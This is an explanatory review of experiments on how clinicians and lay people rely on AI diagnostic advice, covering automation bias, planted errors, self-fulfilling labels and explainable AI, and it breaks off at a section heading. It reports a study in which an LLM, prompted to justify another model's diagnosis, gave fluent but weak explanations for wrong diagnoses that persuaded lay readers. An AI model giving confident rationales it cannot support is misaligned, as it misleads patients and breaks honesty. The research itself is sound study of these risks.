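Thirty-three radiologists assessed 60 patients four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier answers. Another 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The remaining 159 saw each patient only once, so memory of an earlier reading could not affect their answers, but this design allowed comparisons only between averages.

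### An accurate AI, but no average gain

On its own, the AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have agreed more closely with the panel by copying it. A statistical model that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' readings reached 0.88, a small further gain.

The radiologists did not get this benefit. Their probabilities were 18% closer to the AI's predictions when they could see them, but they took about 4% longer and their average distance from the panel's verdict did not shrink significantly. The clinical history reduced that distance by 4%, though some of this small gain may have arisen because the panel had read the same history.

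Laziness and distrust of the AI are unlikely explanations. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results. Before starting, everyone saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and read how well the AI had done against radiologists in earlier research. In a survey at the end, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a probability below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was between 20% and 60%. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the judgement of those who were confident that the finding was absent. Of all the radiologists, 48% did better with the AI than without it.

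Physicians using an LLM have similarly gained less from it than its own performance would suggest. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure what kept physicians with access to GPT-4 from matching its score.

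Other AI tools have helped clinicians. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, which the same review covers, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. The review suggests that the two trials' results may differ because a mark on a mammogram is easier to check than an LLM's diagnosis. A radiologist can look at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible, but neither trial tested it.

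### Too little weight, counted twice

To find out what the radiologists were doing with the AI's predictions, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people update their beliefs, which goes back to the economist David Grether. In terms of odds, it is

final odds = (AI's evidence)^b × (own odds)^d

The radiologist's own odds are the odds she would give without the AI. The AI's evidence multiplies them, as the factors for the laboratory result and the image did in the earlier example. The exponents b and d are the weights she gives these two quantities. Someone who reasons perfectly sets both exponents to 1 and counts as the AI's evidence only what the AI adds to her own reading.

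The model allows for two kinds of mistake. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight compared with her own opinion, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They use "automation bias" only for giving it too much weight, which is narrower than the usual meaning. She can also get the factor itself wrong by double counting, which they call signal dependence neglect.

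Radiologists seemed to make both mistakes. The version of the model with double counting fitted their answers much better than the versions without it, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. With a weight of 0.26, evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by only about 1.4.

An example shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose that one patient in ten has a certain finding. A radiologist studies an X-ray and puts the probability at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, because it has picked up the same features. Its answer adds no new information, so she should stay at 30%. But if she treats the AI as an independent source, its answer looks like evidence for the finding, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. Going from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by almost 4. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she ends up at 40%. If she double counted and gave the AI full weight,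 she would end up at 62%, so her reluctance to follow the AI prevents most of the error from double counting.

For AI predictions between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities on average when they saw the prediction than when they didn't. In the model, a perfect reasoner would have given lower ones.

Underweighting alone cannot produce such harm. A radiologist who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any change the AI makes to her decision is an improvement. Double counting can make her move too far or even in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues checked this by sorting the radiologists' unaided readings according to how double counting would affect the AI's evidence in each case. They measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict of 0 or 1. The average error was 0.22.

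| If the radiologist double counts, the AI's evidence points | Share of readings | Observed change in error with the AI | Predicted change with perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|
| the right way, and is not overstated | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| the right way, but is overstated | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Error fell in the first group and rose in the other two. Weighted by each group's share, the three changes add up to almost zero, which matches the lack of an average gain.

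The model describes the radiologists' answers but not how they reached them. Agarwal and colleagues leave open the possibility that the radiologists reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. They did test another explanation, that fear of being sued makes radiologists raise their probabilities but never lower them. It does not fit, because radiologists lowered theirs when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. One weakness is that nobody can observe what a radiologist noticed in an image, so the researchers had to infer it from her unaided answers. They also had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

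### Which cases should go to the AI, the radiologist or both?

If radiologists misuse some AI predictions, showing them every prediction is not the best policy. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to look for a better one. Under their rule, the AI's prediction determines whether a case goes to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who can see the prediction. They weighed the harm from wrong decisions against the cost of a radiologist's time, which they set at $10 per case. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding.

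The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how much a missed finding costs. For airspace opacity, if a miss costs less than about $100, the AI alone should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should read the cases in which the AI is uncertain. Even when a miss is extremely expensive, the best division gives radiologists a part in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they work without seeing the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to" the AI rather than with it.

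This policy follows from the mistakes radiologists make when they combine the sources. If they made none, they would use the AI in every case they read. At $10,000 per miss, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, and a radiologist with the AI would decide the other 79%. Training that corrected these mistakes could therefore change which policy is best.

Given how radiologists currently perform, the assignment of cases that makes the fewest costly errors does better than radiologists working alone and saves $4.90 of their time per case. But a hospital could not adopt this rule as it stands. It handles one finding at a time, while a radiologist who opens an X-ray to look for airspace opacity may also notice a broken rib. It also uses the AI's own probability to decide which X-rays no radiologist needs to read. If the model made wrong predictions with high confidence for a new hospital's patients,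 the rule would withhold those X-rays from the radiologists who might catch the mistakes. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases the AI was uncertain about.

### What happens when researchers plant errors?

The mistakes in this experiment were errors CheXpert actually made, whereas other researchers plant errors so that they can control how often the advice is wrong and on which cases.

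The best-known early example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

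| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These large drops overstate the harm of wrong advice because they are measured against how radiologists did with right advice, which presumably helped some of them, rather than how they would have done on their own. A product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would also be far worse than those in clinical use.

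A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians' accuracy both with and without AI. As AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports, clinicians in 13 US states were given descriptions and chest X-rays of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. A standard AI model raised it to 75.9%, and a systematically biased model lowered it to 61.7%, a drop about four times as large as the standard model's gain. Two thirds of the participants had not known that AI models could be biased in this way.

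An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors. But like Jabbour's experiment, it also measured how readers performed unaided, so the drop cannot be due only to the loss of good advice.

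### Wrong advice from an LLM

By 2025, researchers had turned to LLMs and to whether training protects the people who use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what LLMs can and cannot do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

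Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half were offered unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the quality of the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

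Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

A single wrong recommendation probably had a larger effect than these averages suggest, because only three of the second group's six cases contained an error. If the errors did no harm on the other three, the loss on the affected cases would be about 28 points. Even that figure includes physicians who never opened the advice.

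The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to the AI's errors. It does not show that the training failed, because untrained physicians might have done much worse with the same errors. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, everyone in the trial had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

### Is the AI to blame, or just the wrong information?

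Qazi and colleagues attribute their result to automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that it shows only the effect of wrong information from any source. A physician who reads a misleading textbook entry or hears a mistaken opinion from a senior colleague will also make more errors. Demonstrating automation bias would require evidence that physicians defer to a machine in a way that they would not defer to another source.

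The objection is correct about the design. Three things could lower the score of the group with errors:

- they lost the correct advice that the other group had on three cases
- they believed wrong information, as they might have from any source
- they gave the information extra credit, or checked it less, because it came from an AI

Only the last of these is automation bias as Zwaan and colleagues understand it, and the trial cannot separate the three.

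A control group that gets the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but labelled as written by an experienced physician would settle the dispute. If that group also scored about 73%, the AI label would have no effect and Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If it scored clearly higher, physicians would be deferring to the advice because it came from an AI. Researchers should also add a group with no advice, to show how much of the gap comes from losing good advice. It would also help to show correct advice under both labels, because a higher score in the "physician" group could otherwise mean that people pay less attention to any advice with that label.

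Some existing evidence favours the objection. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. The findings on algorithm aversion also favour the objection, since some clinicians accept advice more readily when they think a human gave it.

An experiment that varies the label but keeps the wording the same cannot show whether an LLM's writing is more persuasive than a colleague's. LLMs usually produce fluent, confident-sounding text, while a colleague may hesitate or admit to guessing. Testing this would require another group that receives wrong advice in the words of real physicians.

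The dispute matters to patients mainly because the two explanations call for different remedies. Teaching physicians about the weaknesses of AI could help if they defer to machines in particular, but if they are poor at rejecting any plausible wrong advice, they need a way to check it against the case. The Qazi team has since tested warnings in a trial. Whichever explanation is right, an AI that gives advice on every case has many more chances to mislead a physician than a colleague consulted once a week, and the same error can reach every physician who uses the tool.

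### How people who rarely follow an AI can still lose by it

Clinicians seem too trusting in the planted-error experiments, but Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found both over-reliance and under-reliance in the same people. The researchers showed 223 dermatologists in Germany images of 24 skin lesions. The dermatologists rated from 0 to 100 how likely each lesion was to be malignant, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time, and the researchers had made it wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions.

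The dermatologists' judgements hardly changed after they saw the AI's answers. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, but would have been 79% if they had copied the AI.

When the dermatologists' first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they still abandoned their own 14% of the time (82 of 569 cases). Right advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 7, so they gained overall only because right advice was much more common. If they responded to advice in the same way, a tool that was right about 69% of the time would give no overall benefit.

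The difference between 3 and 7 points arises because right advice can improve an answer only if the clinician would otherwise have been wrong, and wrong advice can spoil one only if the clinician would otherwise have been right. The dermatologists began with a wrong answer in 33% of the cases where the AI was right, and with a right answer in 51% of the cases where it was wrong. Wrong advice could therefore do harm in a larger share of cases than right advice could do good. This imbalance is greater for clinicians who are more accurate on their own. A clinician who is right 90% of the time can gain from right advice in only about one case in ten, but wrong advice could spoil her answer in about nine in ten.

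Low average reliance on the AI gives little protection against its wrong advice, because these dermatologists weighted that advice only slightly less than correct advice. Those with more trust in the AI corrected more of their own errors but also gave up more of their correct answers.

The exact switching rates depend on how Küper and colleagues scored the answers. They counted any answer from 41 to 60 on the scale as wrong, whether or not the lesion was malignant. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 60 on a malignant lesion was therefore counted as switching from right to wrong, while a move from 10 to 35 did not count as a switch. They also chose the AI's five errors at random, so some may have been on lesions that were easy to classify. A real AI would probably make mistakes more often on hard lesions, where dermatologists are less able to catch them.

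The design may also explain why the dermatologists were much more resistant than Dratsch's radiologists. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and they knew that the AI would sometimes be wrong. The first ten suggestions the radiologists saw had all been right. Neither experiment can show how much of the difference comes from the design rather than the participants.

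### What does expertise change?

In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with written breast imaging cases, found an even larger difference between two levels of radiology training, with the odds of automation bias about 11 times lower at the higher level. The simulation included only 20 residents, who read descriptions of scans instead of the images, so the true difference could be much smaller.

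In Küper's experiment, dermatologists with more experience trusted and followed the AI less. This made them better at keeping their own right answers but worse at correcting their wrong ones. Dermatologists with more than five years of experience gained about 1 percentage point from the AI, about the same as those with less experience.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found signs of the same trade-off. Their software underlines sentences in a child's record that match the official criteria for autism, counts the matches and suggests a diagnosis. They asked 21 clinicians, about half still in training, to read four real cases each and decide whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. Each clinician had the software's help on two of the four cases.

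| | Still in training | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 13 of 20 right | 15 of 22 right |
| With a right suggestion | 11 of 16 right | 9 of 16 right |
| With a wrong suggestion | 0 of 4 right | 4 of 6 right |

The trainees followed the software in all four decisions where it was wrong, while the trained clinicians resisted most of its errors but got no benefit when it was right. If one trainee had decided differently, the trainees' accuracy when the software was wrong would have been 25% instead of 0%. The wrong suggestions also came from just two cases, so the result may have as much to do with those two children as with the software. Overall, the clinicians were right in 57% of cases with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

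The researchers had meant to remove any mention of the diagnosis from the records, but in one of the two cases they missed a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not. Two of the six clinicians who saw that suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who read the record without it. The suggestion may have drawn attention away from the sentence, but half of the clinicians who didn't see the suggestion also made the wrong decision, even though the record stated the diagnosis.

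Clinicians were no less confident when the software was wrong (an average of 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2) than when it was right (1.31). Those who had finished their training were more confident than trainees but only slightly more accurate (64% compared with 60%).

Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists in their study would do better with the AI. But they cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists who estimated their own accuracy better gained more from the AI.

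## Do clinicians notice when the evidence contradicts the AI?

A clinician who follows wrong advice may still discover the error later from how patients respond to treatment. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians do this, using a task in which an AI's classification of patients was meaningless and the physicians' own results contained the evidence against it.

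### Sixty patients and a meaningless label

The researchers recruited physicians through an online panel and asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive", and the physicians knew nothing else about the patients. They decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

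In Experiment 1, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Vinas and colleagues define effectiveness as the difference between those two rates, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. The 105 physicians, who averaged 13 years of experience, treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "lowly sensitive" ones. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The lower treatment rate resulted in about five fewer recoveries per 30 patients in the "lowly sensitive" group.

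In Experiment 2, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so it had no effect. A new group of 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, but the correct rating for both groups was 0.

The ratings hardly differ between the two experiments, although the drug worked in only one of them. The recovery rate with the drug was the same in both, but the rate without it was 20% where the drug worked and 70% where it didn't. The physicians seem to have given the rate without the drug very little weight, though they did use the ineffective drug somewhat less often.

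The ratings in Experiment 2 probably overstate how strongly the physicians believed in the drug. Ng, Lee and Lovibond, in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, found that people seem to believe more firmly in a false cause when the scale runs in only one direction. On a scale that starts at 0, people can't answer that a drug does harm, so mistakes can only raise the average. Some physicians may also have taken "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recover, which was 70% in both experiments. Neither problem explains why the physicians rated the same drug about 20 points lower for patients with the other label.

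### How a false label comes to look right

The physicians' decisions produced results that seemed to support the AI. The table shows the results a physician would expect for 30 patients in each group at the average treatment rates.

| | Exp. 1, "highly sensitive" | Exp. 1, "lowly sensitive" | Exp. 2, "highly sensitive" | Exp. 2, "lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 26.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
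| Treated and recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Untreated | 3.2 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Untreated and recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| All recoveries | 19.4 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

In Experiment 1, about 65% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" recover, compared with about 48% of the others. The first group does better only because more of them get an effective drug, but a physician who remembers how each group did will conclude that the AI was right. A hospital that checks the label against outcomes will conclude the same, because it would find an AUROC of about 0.59, when a meaningless label should score 0.5.

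Comparing treated with untreated patients within each label would show that the drug works equally well for patients with either label. But this comparison is hard for the "highly sensitive" patients because a typical physician leaves only about three of the 30 untreated, and a physician who treats all 30 has no untreated patients to compare them with.

Raw recoveries can't explain Experiment 2, because both groups recover equally often. The groups still differ in how many patients took the drug and got better, about 16 in one and 8 in the other. People who often see a treatment followed by a recovery tend to credit the treatment, even if just as many patients recover without it. Psychologists call this mistake a causal illusion. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes an earlier experiment by Barberia and colleagues in which teaching people to look at the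 untreated patients weakened the illusion. The teaching seemed to work partly because people who had it gave the drug to fewer patients and so saw more recoveries without it.

The idea that a prediction can produce its own evidence is much older than medical AI. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. Good service brings better tips, so he appears to be right. To test his judgment, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, and risk losing income. A doctor would similarly have to withhold a drug from patients who seem likely to benefit. The physicians in Experiment 1 were better placed than the waiter, because they had already treated more than half of the "lowly sensitive" patients and could see that 70% of them recovered.

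The same loop can mislead the people who monitor a real tool. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model to pick the patients likely to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's AUROC stays the same or rises. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with two kinds of patient and one treatment. A steady AUROC after a hospital starts using a model therefore does not prove that patients are better off.

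### Deference or misleading experience?

The physicians may have rated the drug according to the label because they believed the AI, or the label may have changed whom they treated, and the lopsided results then misled them. In both experiments, physicians who treated more of the "lowly sensitive" patients also rated the drug higher for them (correlations of 0.40 and 0.57). That fits the second explanation, but physicians who doubted the label from the start would also have treated more of these patients and given higher ratings.

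An earlier study by the same team, *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025), separates the two better because it influenced treatment rates directly. The researchers gave 99 internet users nearly the same task as in Experiment 1, but did not attribute the label to an AI. They told one group that the drug budget was tight and the other that it was ample, though both groups could afford to treat everyone.

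The tight-budget group treated far fewer of the patients labelled "barely sensitive" than the ample-budget group did, and rated the drug less effective for them. The difference in treatment rates statistically accounted for the difference in ratings, so misleading experience plays a part. Participants in the ample-budget group deferred to the labels. They treated both kinds of patient at similar rates, and so saw similar results, but still rated the drug more effective for the "highly sensitive" ones.

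In a second experiment with a useless drug, 170 psychology students made the same two mistakes as the physicians later did. They believed that the drug worked, and that it worked better for patients with the favourable label. Medical training gave no obvious protection, though the two studies differ too much to compare directly. The students' results also show that a label can mislead people without any mention of AI. The physician study had no group that got the same label from a human source, so, like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, it can't show that physicians defer to AI in particular.

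It is harder to say whether the physicians were unreasonable. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label could be sensible when a disease is unfamiliar, since doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody had told these physicians whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues still think the effectiveness ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries.

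The evidence against the label was also weaker than it sounds. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, equal recovery rates cannot rule out a true difference of 20 percentage points or more, so a physician who began by trusting the AI could reasonably have kept some belief in the label after 60 patients. Chance is a much weaker justification in Experiment 2, where a physician saw roughly 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate. That result is hard to reconcile with a rating of 68.

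The physicians may also have learned more than the results suggest. They rated the drug only once, at the end, and no group saw a correct label. If physicians with a correct label had shown a gap of 40 points between the two ratings, a gap of 20 would mean the others had noticed about half of the problem. After Experiment 1, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, slightly above neutral, and those who rated it higher did not follow the label significantly more.

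### When a trial and a prediction disagree

In these experiments, participants saw the AI's output before the contrary evidence. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reversed the order, showing physicians the result of a clinical trial and then an AI prediction that sometimes contradicted it.

The 32 participants, nearly all still in training, chose between a "red" and a "blue" treatment in 12 versions of the same case, a 62-year-old man newly diagnosed with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The researchers invented a trial of the two treatments and a machine-learning model's predictions, which were specific to each patient. The trial was randomised, meaning that chance decided who got which treatment, and it always showed that red controlled the cancer for longer, with similar side effects.

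Physicians chose a treatment three times for each case. They made the first choice with the trial alone and the second after also seeing the model's prediction. Before the third, they read about the model, including how well it had performed at other hospitals and whether its training data included patients like the one in the case.

In three of the cases, the model predicted no survival benefit from red and no important difference in side effects. The cases differed in whether the trial and the model's training data covered patients like the one described.

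| Who was covered | Chose blue after the trial | After the prediction | After reading about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient covered by both | 0 of 32 | 21 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Covered by the model only | 7 of 32 | 25 of 32 | 27 of 32 |
| Covered by neither | 7 of 32 | 30 of 32 | 29 of 32 |

Most physicians switched to the treatment the model favoured before they knew anything about the model's quality. When the model's predictions contradicted the trial's finding that red was better for survival and also showed worse side effects with red, 28 of 32 switched, even though the trial applied to the patient. But only 9 of 32 switched when the model predicted better survival with red but more side effects.

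The third row is the most worrying because only three physicians changed their choice after learning that the model's training data included no patient like this one. On a 10-point scale, their average rating of the model's reliability fell from 5.6 to 4.8, and their confidence in their own decision fell from 6.4 to 5.5. As with the nurses and physicians in Choudhury's pilot, doubts about the AI did not stop people from following it. The warning had more effect when the prediction was mixed. In a case where the model predicted no survival benefit from red but worse side effects with blue, nine physicians changed their choice after reading the warning.

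Six participants later talked through the third-row case in an interview. All six moved to or stayed with blue when they saw the prediction, but four went back to red after reading about the model. One of the two who kept blue regarded the warning as a minor disclaimer because the model had performed well overall. The four who went back to red may have thought harder because they had to explain themselves, or because a researcher was watching.

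Hussain and colleagues interpret the switching as a tendency towards automation bias, but the design allows other explanations. Physicians always saw the trial results first, and asking them again after each new piece of information may have suggested that they should change their answer. The screen also labelled the trial results "population level" and the predictions "patient level", which could make the predictions sound more relevant. Because the treatments were fictitious, no case had a correct answer to score the physicians against.

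### When is it reasonable to prefer the prediction?

A trial average and a personal prediction can disagree and both be right. If red raises the chance of surviving five years by 15 percentage points in three quarters of patients and lowers it by 5 points in the rest, a trial of all of them will correctly show an average gain of 10 points. A model that can identify the quarter who do worse on red will correctly recommend blue for them. Many patients also do not resemble those in trials. Hussain and colleagues cite registry studies in which about 40% of people with myeloma would not have qualified for the trials behind their treatments, so a doctor who relies on those trials to treat them is also extrapolating.

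It is hard to tell whether the model has found a real exception. Random assignment made the trial's two groups alike on average, but a model trained on ordinary records learns from patients whose doctors chose their treatment. If doctors tended to give red to frailer patients, red may look worse than it is, just as insulin looked harmful in the simulation by Carriero and colleagues.

That simulation also showed that high accuracy does not settle this. The physicians read that the model had a concordance index of 0.91, which means it could usually predict which of two patients would do well for longer. But they needed evidence about the difference between red and blue for the same patient.

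When the model's training data covered the patient, the text physicians read added that similar patients had been equally likely to get either treatment. This makes it less likely that doctors had steered the sicker ones towards red, though something missing from the records could still have guided their choices. In three cases, physicians also learned whether the model could reproduce the trial's result when the researchers applied it to past patients who resembled those in the trial. Failure would be a strong warning that the model misjudges the treatments, while success would be reassuring mostly for patients like those in the trial. Physicians' confidence moved in the right direction after both results, but 20 of the 32 could not correctly describe the check afterwards.

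By these standards, choosing blue was defensible in the first two rows of the table once the physicians had read about the model, but not on the prediction alone. If the trial had recorded the genetic risk that drove the prediction, a doctor could also check how high-risk patients in the trial had fared, to test the prediction on randomised data. In the third row, both the trial and the model required extrapolation. Red is the better default there because the trial had at least compared the treatments fairly in other patients, while the model's prediction was for a kind of patient absent from its training data. A doctor might still have had good reasons to choose blue for a frail man with kidney disease.

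Clinicians would also be wrong to always side with the trial or with their own judgement. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can outperform physicians only if it sometimes disagrees with them. It can help most when they disagree, but physicians do not know how to use these disagreements well.

### What these tasks leave out

Physicians in both studies had almost no knowledge of their own to check the AI against. The drugs had no names, and the sensitivity task included no history, examination or laboratory results. This may be why they followed the AI so readily, whereas the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment, who could study the X-ray themselves, gave its predictions too little weight. A physician who knew the drug might have recognised an implausible label at once.

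The sensitivity task also omitted side effects. *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* reports that people come to believe in a useless treatment more easily when it has no side effects, partly because they use it more. Physicians would have a reason to withhold a real drug that made patients ill, and they would then see more recoveries without it. In the myeloma study, physicians could not postpone the decision, consult a colleague or ask the patient which risks mattered most.

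In other respects, the experiments made the AI's errors easier to notice than they would be on a ward. The physicians in the sensitivity task treated 60 patients with one disease in a single sitting and learned every outcome immediately. A hospital doctor may see a few such patients a year, give each of them several treatments, and never hear what happened to them after they went home. Detecting a false label in those conditions would probably require pooling records from many doctors, with enough treated and untreated patients under each label to compare.

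## How do patients and other lay people judge an AI diagnosis?

Patients who use real tools, such as an app that checks a photo of a mole for cancer, often know as little about the problem as the physicians in the drug and myeloma experiments did. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how lay people and physicians respond to such a tool. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the preprint in August 2026.

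### Melanoma or harmless mole?

The 623 lay participants first learned the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs for melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. The signs are asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a large diameter, and change over time ("evolving"). Each person then judged 12 photographs, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles, with and without the AI's answer. The researchers picked the photographs so that the AI was right on 10 of the 12, close to its real accuracy.

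Each participant saw the AI's answer in one of four forms. The simplest gave only the prediction and the model's confidence. The other three added a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short plain-language explanation from an LLM.

With the AI, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The preprint gives these changes in percentage points:

| Form of output | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
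|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), gives the same main result for the journal version, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21% with LLM explanations.

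The LLM explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Overall, people still benefited because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a less accurate tool, the benefit would disappear once accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%, whichever of the four forms they saw.

The ranking of the forms is less certain than it appears in the table. The LLM explanation significantly widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice compared with the prediction alone, but neither the larger gain from right advice nor the larger loss from wrong advice was significant on its own.

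Almost all the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. For melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The AI therefore reduced false alarms but did not clearly help people find more cancers. It also narrowed the difference in accuracy between light and dark skin from 3.2 points to 1.7, probably because the researchers had trained the model to perform evenly across skin tones.

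### Why weak explanations persuaded people

Xu and colleagues gave the LLM the photograph and another model's diagnosis, and told it to explain the reason for that diagnosis. The LLM had no information about how the other model had reached the diagnosis, and it got the same instruction when the diagnosis was wrong.

In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the LLM explained that one half of the mole did not match the other. Benign moles of this kind are often lopsided too, so the feature was poor evidence of cancer. But a lay person who checked the explanation against the photograph could have become more convinced of the diagnosis.

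Three dermatologists rated how correct and how informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people's accuracy rose by 9 to 12 points more with an LLM explanation than with a heat map or similar images. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the journal version, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

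The photographs may account for some of this. If the signs in a photograph are subtle, the LLM may have little specific to point to, and people may also be more likely to misjudge the photograph on their own, which gives the AI more chances to help. The instructions to the LLM may also matter. It was told to be brief and list only criteria it was certain of, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made it sound more confident. An LLM told to give the evidence for and against the diagnosis might have a different effect.

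### Did physicians resist the AI's errors?

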